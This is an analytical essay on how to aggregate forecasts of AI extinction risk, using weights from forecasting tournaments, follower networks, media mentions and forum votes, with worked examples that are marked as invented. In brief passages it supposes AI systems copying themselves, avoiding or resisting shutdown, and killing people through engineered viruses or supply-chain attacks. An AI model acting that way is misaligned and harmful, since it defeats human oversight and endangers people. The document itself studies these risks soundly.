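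Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, raised the main criticism in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He questioned whether the method encourages experts to be honest about each separate question and whether its advantage holds up on new questions. To test the second point, he removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still do better in at least 9 of 14 studies about 21% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an advantage.

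Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because each removal shifts weight towards the experts who did worse on the removed question. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both get the same weight, so their combined forecast for heads is 50%. If the tester removes one of the tails, the first expert now has the better record and gets four times the second's weight. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the tail that was removed. If the tester removes a head instead, the forecast for heads falls to 32%.

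This is a convincing reason to think Clemen's test understated the advantage, but it doesn't show by how much. Cooke therefore split the questions in half in 13 larger studies and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.12%, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is about 0.5%, which is still low.

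Cooke invented the method and co-wrote most of the studies that support it. In two analyses by other researchers, Lin and Cheng, performance weights did significantly better across 28 studies, but not across 40. Colson and Cooke note that Lin and Cheng also removed one question at a time, and that many of their figures don't match the original studies. The expert data are public, so others can check.

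Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are better than others. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, one question at a time. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score would exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The differences in skill are therefore real, at least among questions of the same kind. This record is a good reason to use performance weights for volcanoes or ice sheets, where the test questions closely resemble the target questions.

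### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to test people who also forecast extinction was a 2022 tournament designed by the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for long-term outcomes. The institute therefore combined short-term questions, which it could soon score, with long-term ones, and rewarded participants for good arguments as well as good forecasts.

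The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, answered up to 172 questions. According to Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts and wrote up their reasons over four stages. They could win prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better. For questions about dates after 2030, the institute also rewarded them for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

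**Median forecasts of AI risk in the XPT**

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The teams' written arguments show some of the reasons for the gap. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to devote resources to killing them. The more worried participants listed many possible methods, from engineered viruses to attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once.

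Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, some participants also estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median was still six times as high.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had substantially changed the other's views, even though participants had an incentive to persuade each other. Because the groups did not converge, anyone summarising their forecasts has to choose how much weight to give each group, and a good test of accuracy would be a natural way to decide.

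### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had nearly identical accuracy overall. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

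Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters did so by more.

**Probability that each group gave to the AI progress that occurred**

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
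| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Treating these outcomes as four yes-or-no questions gives Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Someone who had answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But the four outcomes are closer to one large surprise than to four separate tests, because they all depend on how quickly AI models improve, and a person who misjudged that would get all four wrong.

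By contrast, both groups overestimated progress on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, though by less than the experts did. On all these questions the superforecasters expected less change than the experts, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. An overall score doesn't show this difference, and weighting AI forecasts by accuracy on the climate questions would wrongly favour the superforecasters.

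The mix of questions can also favour forecasters who expect little change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Expecting little change is usually sensible, but it would be badly wrong if AI caused a sudden break with the past.

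The institute also found that the most accurate participants did not share a view of the long-term risks. Correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result has a direct consequence for performance weights. The difference between a weighted average and a plain one is:

weighted average − plain average = (w₁ − 1/n)p₁ + (w₂ − 1/n)p₂ + … + (wₙ − 1/n)pₙ

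The change in the average is a sum with one term per person. Each term is the difference between that person's weight and an equal share, multiplied by their position. If accurate people are no more or less worried than inaccurate ones, the positive and negative terms roughly cancel out in a large group. Weighting the XPT participants by short-run accuracy should therefore barely change the average estimate of extinction risk, while reducing the effective number of voices. In a small panel the terms may not cancel, but any change is likely to be due to chance in who is on the panel.

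The near-zero correlation compares short-run accuracy with what people believe about 2100, because nobody knows yet who is right. It therefore doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for judging long-run risk. Skilled forecasters might still be slightly better judges of the risk, and 38 questions may be too few to identify them. But the data show no sign that more accurate forecasters lean towards either side of the debate. The evidence doesn't justify dismissing the experts' 3% because superforecasters have better records, or the superforecasters' 0.38% because they underestimated AI progress.

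### Reciprocal scoring

The organisers of a forecasting tournament in 2022 can't wait until 2100 to pay people for being right about that year. Reciprocal scoring instead rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts, which the organisers can check as soon as the tournament ends. They hope that careful forecasters will come fairly close to the truth, which would give anyone predicting those forecasts a reason to work out the truth too.

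In the XPT, participants forecast each long-term risk and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and they were scored on how accurate those predictions were. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, and in both groups people with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of experts, which was only five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts.

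Using these scores as weights would therefore greatly lower the estimated risk. Hadshar thinks this would be justified if reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy in general, and mentions evidence that they do for short-term questions. But the two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters' answers, which may just show that they know their colleagues well, since they are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

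More broadly, reciprocal scoring rewards conformity. A participant who firmly believes the risk of extinction is 10%, but expects the superforecasters' median to be about 0.4%, earns the most by predicting 0.4%. Predicting the median correctly is no evidence against the 10%. If the whole group makes the same mistake, the people who best predict that mistake get the highest scores. If the institute had applied the method to the Mathematical Olympiad question, someone who correctly predicted the superforecasters' 2.3% would have had a perfect reciprocal score, even though the same figure as a forecast of a gold medal would have had a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible.

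Reciprocal scores are therefore useful for encouraging people to take long-term questions seriously and find out what others think. But they are a poor basis for weights unless the organisers can show that high scorers are also more accurate on questions whose answers are now known, preferably ones the group as a whole got wrong.

### Looking for questions that would move both sides

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to identify what divides them, to try to find out why the disagreement persisted. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried experts, recruited through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The institute chose the groups because they disagreed, so their answers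 don't represent superforecasters or experts in general.

The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. At the start, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.10%, and the worried group's was 25%. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants attributed their changes of mind to something other than the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably isn't the main reason they still disagreed.

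The participants also searched for cruxes, which the project defined as questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100 the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said this finding would worry them more, and the worried group said its absence would reassure them. Even so, the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of more than 20.

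The search helps to explain why the XPT's results are such weak evidence of who is right. Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either group, and all four of the AI outcomes in the table above measure capabilities. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). They disagreed about what would follow, and a good record of forecasting benchmark scores has little bearing on that. The sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

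One reader of the institute's forum post went further, writing that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so an argument's failure to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. This is a reasonable starting point, since most predictions of disaster fail. The inference is weaker when the records come from subjects where change is slow. Superforecasters had already underestimated the pace of AI progress, so their scepticism is some evidence against an argument about AI risk but isn't decisive.

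### Test-based weights on the panel

Suppose the eight-person panel took a test of short-term forecasts about AI, and the organisers used the results to set the weights in the first section's table. D gets 0.4, B gets 0.3, E gets 0.2 and F gets 0.1. The other four fall below the cut-off.

(0.3 × 1%) + (0.4 × 5%) + (0.2 × 10%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 6.3%

The sum of the squared weights is 0.30, so the effective number of voices is 3.3. The weighted result is far below the plain average of 22.9%, mainly because G and H, who gave 50% and 95%, have no influence.

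The average doesn't depend heavily on any one of the four people with non-zero weight. Removing each of them in turn and rescaling the other weights gives averages between 4.8% and 8.6%. The cut-off matters more. If H had just passed the test and received a weight of 5%, with the other weights reduced in proportion, the average would be 10.7%. Overconfident people sometimes beat well-calibrated ones by luck, so a ten-question test is a fragile basis for an exclusion that changes the average this much.

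Panel members who did well on the test also tend to be less worried, a pattern that the XPT didn't find. The correlation between their test-based weights and their estimates is about −0.45, though a correlation of that size often arises by chance with only eight people. The 6.3% accurately describes what the panel's best short-term forecasters believe, but calling it a better estimate of the risk than 22.9% requires separate evidence that their skill carries over to AI risk.

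Organisers who think that tested accuracy partly carries over to extinction can mix the two sets of weights. If they base a share t of the weight on the test, the average is t × 6.3% + (1 − t) × 22.9%. It is 14.6% when t is one half, and 21.2% when t is one tenth. Nobody has measured t for extinction, and the XPT gives little reason to set it high. Publishing t lets readers see how much the result depends on the organisers' trust in the test.

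### When performance weights are justified

The case for performance weights is strongest when the test and the target question concern the same kind of event over a similar period. A panel forecasting next year's AI benchmark scores could reasonably weight its members by how well they forecast this year's. The same method may work for AI-related accidents and cyberattacks once there have been enough of them to score forecasts against. The organisers should use at least ten questions that don't all depend on the same trend, and check that the weighted forecast beats a plain average on questions that weren't used to set the weights. They should also give everyone the same test, because a person who chooses only easy questions can get an excellent Brier score.

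That last requirement limits the method's use for collections of famous people's views, because a chief executive who has never taken the test has no score. Giving such people a weight of zero treats them as if they had failed, and a guessed score would not reflect tested accuracy. It is more honest to show their positions separately and apply performance weights only to those who took the test.

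For now, a summary that gives a performance-weighted average for extinction by 2100 should label it "what accurate short-term forecasters believe" and show the equal-weight result next to it. The average should also use recent forecasts. The XPT's participants stopped updating theirs on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, and some may have changed their minds since.

The next large set of results will arrive in 2030. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Other questions concern how many people in rich countries have or are looking for a job, and how much American companies spend on computer research. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration will also have answers by then.

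These results could strengthen the case for performance weights. If the participants who did best on the questions settled by 2025 also do best on those for 2030, their skill will have lasted at least eight years. The case would be stronger still if the most accurate participants turned out to hold similar views about 2100, since their views currently span the whole range. The most valuable evidence would come from questions close to the causes of a catastrophe, such as whether AI systems resist shutdown and how well governments and companies respond to early warnings. Even then, the institute leaves open how much a good record up to 2030 should count towards a forecast for 2100.

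## Weighting by audience

Chief executives and famous scientists seldom take forecasting tests, but anyone can estimate the size of their audiences. A reach weight gives each person a share of the summary in proportion to their audience. The easiest measure to find is the follower count, which is the number of accounts subscribed to someone's posts, though many subscribers will never see a given post. Views are the number of times a post appeared on a screen, including repeat appearances to the same person. Media mentions are the number of articles or broadcasts that name someone. Network authority gives more weight to followers who have many followers of their own.

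People can attract followers by being funny, rich, alarming or early to join a platform, none of which helps them judge the risk of extinction. Some people still treat reach as a sign of expertise, because they think audiences stay with those who inform them well. Reach also has the advantages of changing quickly and covering company researchers who have stopped publishing.

### Followers on the eight-person panel

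**Follower weights on the panel (all figures invented)**

| Person | Probability (%) | Followers | Weight | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 900,000 | 50.0% | 0.05 |
| F | 20 | 600,000 | 33.3% | 6.67 |
| H | 95 | 250,000 | 13.9% | 13.19 |
| The other five | 1 to 50 | 50,000 | 2.8% | 0.45 |
| **Total** | | **1,800,000** | **100%** | **20.4** |

The result is close to the equal-weight mean of 22.9% only by coincidence, so the match doesn't show that follower weights do little harm. Three people hold 97% of the weight, and the effective number of voices is 2.6. The average is near 20% only because A's huge audience offsets H's extreme estimate. It would be 40.6% without A and 8.3% without H.

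Suppose H goes on a popular podcast and gains 650,000 followers, for a total of 900,000. The weighted average rises from 20.4% to 40.2%, although nobody has changed their mind and no new evidence about AI has appeared. The effective number of voices also rises, from 2.6 to 3.0, so a reader who checked only that number would think the summary had improved.

The clearest sign of a reach effect is that the summary changes while the recorded positions stay the same. Organisers can check for this by recalculating the current average with last year's follower counts. They should also look for sudden jumps in a single account's follower count, because people can buy followers.

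### Authority in a follower network

PageRank is the best-known measure of network authority. Google's founders devised it to rank web pages by the links between them, and it works equally well on a social network if each "follow" counts as a link. An account scores highly if high-scoring accounts follow it. That sounds circular, but repeating a simple calculation solves it:

1. Give every account an equal share of the total score.
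2. Let each account divide its score equally among the accounts it follows.
3. Add up what each account receives. This is its new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores stop changing.

Take three invented accounts. Ana follows Ben and Cleo, Ben follows Cleo, and Cleo follows Ana.

**PageRank scores for three accounts (%)**

| Account | Followers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Final |
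|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 40 |
| Ben | 1 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 20 |
| Cleo | 2 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 40 |

In round 1, Ana receives all of Cleo's 33.3%, Ben receives half of Ana's, and Cleo receives the other half of Ana's plus all of Ben's. Ana and Ben have one follower each, but Ana ends up with twice Ben's score because her follower, Cleo, has a high score and passes all of it to Ana, while Ana passes only half of hers to Ben.

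The usual version of PageRank adds a correction, because a small group of accounts that follow only one another would otherwise trap the score. In each round, accounts pass on 85% of their score through their follows, and the remaining 15% is shared equally among all accounts. With this correction, Ana has 38.8% of the score, Ben 21.5% and Cleo 39.7%.

Some versions give the 15% only to accounts on a chosen starting list. If Ben is the only one on it, his score rises from 21.5% to 28.9%, and Ana's falls to 32.7%. Whoever wrote the list caused this change, since nobody has followed or unfollowed anyone.

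Among researchers, PageRank resembles a continuous form of peer nomination. It is harder to inflate than a follower count because a thousand fake accounts that nobody follows have little score to pass on. However, researchers also follow rivals, employers, comedians and people they enjoy arguing with, so following someone doesn't necessarily show trust in their judgement. If a leading scientist follows only three accounts and one of them posts pictures of puppies, that account gets a third of the score the scientist passes on.

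### Two lists built from X

A 2025 project used this approach to map the discussion of AI on X. Its creator chose about 50 accounts that seemed to offer high-quality discussion, then used follower links to find more and rank them by authority. To keep celebrities from filling the list, the creator used a language model to score up to 1,000 recent posts from each account for relevance to AI. The creator also removed organisations and everyone with more than 300,000 followers, reasoning that very popular accounts add little to a map of a specialist community.

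The leaderboard also shows a rough p(doom) for each person, which a language model estimated from posts and web searches. An average of these estimates weighted by authority would be unreliable, because both the estimates and the weights are doubtful. The creator didn't publish such an average, but readers could easily calculate one.

The 300,000-follower limit is reasonable for finding lesser-known specialists, but it could badly distort a summary of opinion. On the eight-person panel, it removes A and F. H, with 250,000 followers, stays and now has 83% of the remaining audience, so the follower-weighted average rises from 20.4% to 81.9%. A limit of 200,000 would also remove H and lower the average to 16.1%. The real project ranked people by authority instead of followers, which may soften the effect, but measuring by how much would require running the ranking at several limits.

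The starting list is harder to test. Safety researchers tend to follow other safety researchers, and people who build open-source models follow one another, so a search that starts in one community will map that community first. A later project began with six well-known accounts and kept adding the highest-ranked person until it had a core of about 200. Sam Altman came first and Andrej Karpathy, one of the original six, came second. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ranked above Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into how neural networks work internally, though both were on the starting list. A language model's ratings of the quality of people's posts showed no clear relationship with network rank. This is weak evidence because the ratings varied between runs, but it doesn't support the idea that people with more authority on X are more insightful. Researchers who seldom post on X hardly appear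 in the ranking.

Digg, a news site that let users vote on stories in the 2000s, relaunched in May 2026 as a guide to AI news. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that the site follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, selected through the network of connections on X. Altman headed the list at launch, with Elon Musk, Karpathy and Yann LeCun near the top. According to Gizmodo's *Remember Digg?*, the site picks stories by analysing their popularity and the sentiment about them on X, and shows the profile pictures of people posting about each one. Digg's chief executive, Kevin Rose, says its job is to find the "signal" in the noise.

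A closed list limits manipulation by bots. An earlier relaunch, in January 2026, lasted only two months because bots overwhelmed it and the company could no longer trust its own votes. A bot outside the 1,000 has no direct influence on a ranking of what those 1,000 people discuss. The drawback is that everyone else outside the list has none either, including the climate modellers, biologists and nuclear specialists whose knowledge bears on how a catastrophe might happen.

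Altman, Musk, Karpathy and LeCun each have well over 300,000 followers, so the 2025 project's rule would exclude all four. Its list of influential people in AI therefore can't have the same top names as Digg's, though both are based on connections on X. Both lists are defensible because they have different purposes. The 2025 project aims to find specialists whom other specialists follow, while Digg aims to find stories that prominent people are discussing.

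Neither measures agreement. If 200 of Digg's 1,000 people shared a forecast of extinction to mock it, the forecast would get as much attention as if they had all endorsed it. Sentiment analysis might detect the mockery, but it wouldn't show what probability any of them would give extinction.

USC Viterbi's *Digg This* describes research on the original Digg by Kristina Lerman, who found that an item's popularity depended less on its content than on the poster's connections. She could predict a story's eventual popularity from the network's first reactions. A well-connected person's opinion can therefore spread widely for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

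### Do people with large audiences know more?

The largest comparison of reach and scientific standing is about climate change. In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) compared 386 prominent "contrarians", who reject the consensus on climate change, with the 386 most cited climate scientists. They counted how often each person appeared in about 100,000 media articles. The contrarians appeared in 26,072 articles, 49% more than the scientists, who appeared in 17,530. In 30 leading mainstream outlets the two groups were almost level, with 2,482 articles against 2,463.

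Many of the contrarians were politicians or business people, so Petersen and colleagues also compared the 224 contrarians who had published research with the 224 most cited scientists. Weights calculated from their totals depend heavily on the measure used.

**Share of the weight that the 224 published contrarians would receive**

| Measure | Contrarians | Scientists | Contrarians' share |
|---|---|---|---|
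| Citations | 130,833 | 992,206 | 12% |
| Articles in 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 | 42% |
| Articles in all outlets | 16,670 | 15,896 | 51% |

The contrarians would make up about an eighth of a summary weighted by citations, but half of one weighted by media mentions. The mainstream outlets were closer to the scientific literature than the wider collection of news sites and blogs was, but still far from it. Petersen and colleagues suggest that journalists may have quoted both sides to try to balance their stories.

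These figures don't show that rejecting the consensus makes people famous. The team found its contrarians through the speaker lists of a sceptical conference, the author list of a sceptical report, and a website that profiles people who dispute climate science, so they were likely to be publicly active already. It chose the scientists because other researchers cited them, whether or not they had ever spoken to a reporter. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020), in *Addendum*, accept that it would be "tautological" to conclude from these groups that contrarians have more media visibility and scientists more authority. The team also counted every mention of a name, so an article attacking a contrarian counted as much as one praising them. The study is strong evidence that weighting by reach and weighting by citations can give very different results, but weaker evidence about why they differ.

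Citations and followers also diverged during the COVID-19 pandemic, in a dispute with eminent scientists on both sides. In October 2020, the Great Barrington Declaration called for protecting vulnerable people while others resumed normal life, and the John Snow Memorandum called for continued restrictions to suppress the virus. In a 2022 paper in BMJ Open, the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis compared their main signatories. By his measure, 21 of the Declaration's 47 (about 45%) and 15 of the Memorandum's 34 (about 44%) were among the most cited authors in their fields. But by April 2021, only three of the Declaration's signatories had more than 50,000 Twitter followers, compared with ten of the Memorandum's. Ioannidis argued that this difference may have made the Memorandum look like the dominant scientific view.

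His paper also used the Kardashian index, which divides a scientist's followers by the number their citations would predict:

predicted followers = 43.3 × citations^0.32

The Kardashian index divides a scientist's number of Twitter followers by the number predicted from their citations. A scientist with 10,000 citations is predicted to have about 825 followers, so one with 50,000 followers has an index of about 61. An index above 5 supposedly marks a person whose fame exceeds their scientific contribution. Critics objected that the biologist Neil Hall had proposed the index in 2014 as a joke. Hall based the formula on only 40 scientists, years before the pandemic brought epidemiologists a mass audience. The formula also assumes that followers should reflect citations, but explaining a new disease to the public is a good reason to have many followers and few papers.

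This criticism doesn't undermine the plain follower counts, but they don't establish what most experts believed. Each side chose its own main signatories, so the two sides could have equal shares of highly cited names even if their support among scientists in general was very unequal. The counts are also no evidence of which policy was better.

Testing whether famous people have better judgement requires comparing their predictions with outcomes, as Philip Tetlock did in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The experts whom the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Tetlock's explanation is that the media prefer the bold, simple stories told by people who interpret everything through one big idea. He argues that these people forecast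 less accurately than those who draw on many ideas and add qualifications, which improve their forecasts but make them less entertaining on television.

The finding comes from politics, where forecasters learn within a few years whether they were right, so it may not apply to AI. It also doesn't justify giving famous people less weight, since a general tendency is weak evidence about any one person. But an editor who wants to treat reach as a sign of accuracy needs evidence that people with larger audiences are more accurate, and the best-known test found that they are not.

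### Two posts in September 2026

Jacob Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there and earlier work at OpenAI. His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) traces the "ferocious news cycle" that followed to that post and Evan Hubinger's reply, which gave a figure of more than 10% for the next decade.

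The post's views may have come from a smaller number of very interested people who saw it many times, rather than from almost all of the roughly 125 million people who used X daily on mobile devices in January 2026. Views include repeat viewings, and Axios describes AI enthusiasts as a tiny part of X's audience. The view count shows that the post was very prominent, but not how many people read it or what they thought of it.

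The posts contain much less information about expert belief. Hubinger's post gives one person's probability. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that he also wrote that the risk from present models is low and that his concern is superintelligence arising from self-improving AI systems.

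Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior staff express more fear in private than in public. He was reporting other people's beliefs, and Hubinger's "we really do earnestly believe" partly supports what he said. But Coxon didn't give a probability, and someone who puts the chance at 1% could honestly say that AI "could" kill everyone. Neither man said how many colleagues he had in mind.

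Estimates as high as Hubinger's were also already public. Scribner's list puts Musk and Dario Amodei in the same range, though without Hubinger's ten-year limit. If Hubinger had joined the 1,321 researchers behind the AI Impacts survey's 16.2% mean and answered 10%, he would have lowered that mean by about 0.005 percentage points. The two questions differ, so this only illustrates how little one answer changes the mean of a large survey.

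Hubinger's job probably increased the effect. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. This is a good reason to label the figure as a personal judgement, but a weaker reason to withhold it, because people who want to know what safety researchers believe need the researchers to tell them.

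Other well-known researchers soon joined in. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knows how to estimate it.

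These reactions are useful records of what Christiano and Hinton think, but they are not a fresh sample of expert opinion. Hinton was commenting on a number already in the news. An editor who counts Hubinger's 10% and Hinton's comment as two independent estimates of 10% will overstate how much experts agree. Dozens of articles about the same two posts increase the number of media mentions without adding any new expert opinions.

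Journalists' choice of sources also affects which views readers see. All five experts in the International Business Times article warn that AI could end the human species. A CNN report carried by Scripps News quotes two people who are very worried, Nate Soares and Thomas Larsen, and three who doubt the predictions: Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University and Herbert Lin of Stanford. The share of worried experts is 100% in one article and 40% in the other. Each percentage reflects an editor's idea of what the story needed, so neither is an estimate of expert opinion.

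The CNN report is more useful for its arguments than for its head count, and readers can weigh those arguments without knowing how many followers anyone has. Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, argues that a design for a deadly virus is far from a working virus, because each step of making one can fail. Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. Soares replies that a superintelligent AI could develop methods no human has imagined, so ruling out known methods provides little reassurance.

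### Measuring what the public hears

Reach weights are best suited to showing which views the public encounters, but an average is usually the wrong way to present the result. The panel's average of 20.4% doesn't show that half of all follows go to A, who thinks the risk is negligible, whereas grouping the estimates does.

**Which estimates the panel's followers meet (all figures invented)**

| Estimate | People | Share of people | Share of followers |
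|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or less | A, B, C | 37.5% | 51.4% |
| 5% to 20% | D, E, F | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| 50% or more | G, H | 25.0% | 14.6% |

Someone who learned about the panel only through social media would probably think its members are less worried than they really are. That gap between the last two columns is a finding about public debate, and an editor could use it to decide whose views need more coverage.

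Follower counts are still a crude measure of exposure. For example, A may post mostly about programming and mention extinction once a month, while H mentions it 20 times. If every follower saw every post, H's warnings would get 5 million views a month and A's reassurance 900,000, although A has more than three times as many followers. Organisers should therefore count views of statements about AI risk rather than the followers of the people who make them. They should also allow for overlap, since many of A's followers may follow F too.

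For news coverage, someone has to read the articles, or check a language model's reading of them, to separate a person's own claim from a passing mention or an attack. The choice of outlets also matters. A companion analysis to the 2025 leaderboard compared posts about AI on Bluesky, whose users lean left, and Truth Social, whose users lean right. It found almost no enthusiasm for AI on Bluesky but a fair amount on Truth Social. The Truth Social sample was much smaller, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a study of either site alone would misrepresent what Americans hear.

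The result also needs to state the period it covers. A count for the second week of September 2026 would mostly measure two posts and the reactions to them, while an annual total would not show how suddenly the subject reached a mass audience. Monthly figures would show both the surge and how long it lasted.

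## Ranking by votes and popularity

Many websites rank opinions about AI by upvotes, likes or other popularity scores. Votes show that some people reacted to a statement, while audience figures measure how many could have seen it.

People vote for different reasons. Someone who upvotes a comment that puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 95% may agree with it, or may disagree but admire the argument, like the person who wrote it, or want other people to see it and reply. If 60 people upvote the comment and ten agree with it, a site that presents the 60 votes as support overstates agreement sixfold.

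### One panel on two forums

Suppose a safety forum and a machine-learning forum each cast 300 votes on the eight-person panel, and an editor uses the votes as weights.

**Vote weights on the panel (all figures invented)**

| Person | Probability (%) | Weight, safety forum | Weight, machine-learning forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3.3% | 30.0% |
| B | 1 | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| C | 2 | 3.3% | 16.7% |
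| D | 5 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| E | 10 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| F | 20 | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| G | 50 | 30.0% | 2.7% |
| H | 95 | 16.7% | 0.7% |
| **Weighted average** | | **36.7%** | **5.5%** |
| Effective number of voices | | 5.3 | 5.2 |

The safety forum's result is more than six times the other forum's, although the panel's positions are the same in both cases. The effective number of voices is also almost the same, so readers could not detect the problem from it. Each average reflects whose contributions that forum's voters favour, and those voters chose their forum partly because of what they already believed.

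Combining the two sets of votes gives 21.1%, but that figure depends on how many voters each forum has. If the safety forum had three times as many voters with the same preferences, the combined result would be 28.9%. An editor can check for this bias by putting the same statements to a different community and comparing the results.

### Karma and agreement

The simplest popularity score is net upvotes, which is upvotes minus downvotes. It hides disagreement, because a comment with 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes has the same score as one with 5 upvotes and no downvotes.

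LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum also give stronger votes to users with more karma, which is the total score of a user's posts and comments. According to LessWrong's *Vote strength*, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two from a user with at least 1,000 karma. Holding down the button casts a strong vote, which is worth one point from a new user, six from someone with 1,000 karma and nine from someone with 10,000. The maximum is 16 points, at 500,000 karma. If six new users upvote a comment and one user with 10,000 karma strongly downvotes it, the comment's score is −3.

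LessWrong's reason for weighting votes by karma is that people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than new sign-ups. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, a discussion on the EA Forum, supporters add that the system makes moderation manageable, especially during controversies. Critics reply that people earn karma by commenting often and in the forum's usual tone, so the system reinforces existing opinion. One participant was more concerned about strong votes, because anyone can gain influence by using them more often.

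Complaints about unequal voting power sometimes exaggerate it. In *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one user objected that insiders had up to 16 times an outsider's voting power. Another user had already pointed out that nobody on the EA Forum had 25,000 karma, so a strong vote there would have been worth at most nine points on LessWrong's scale.

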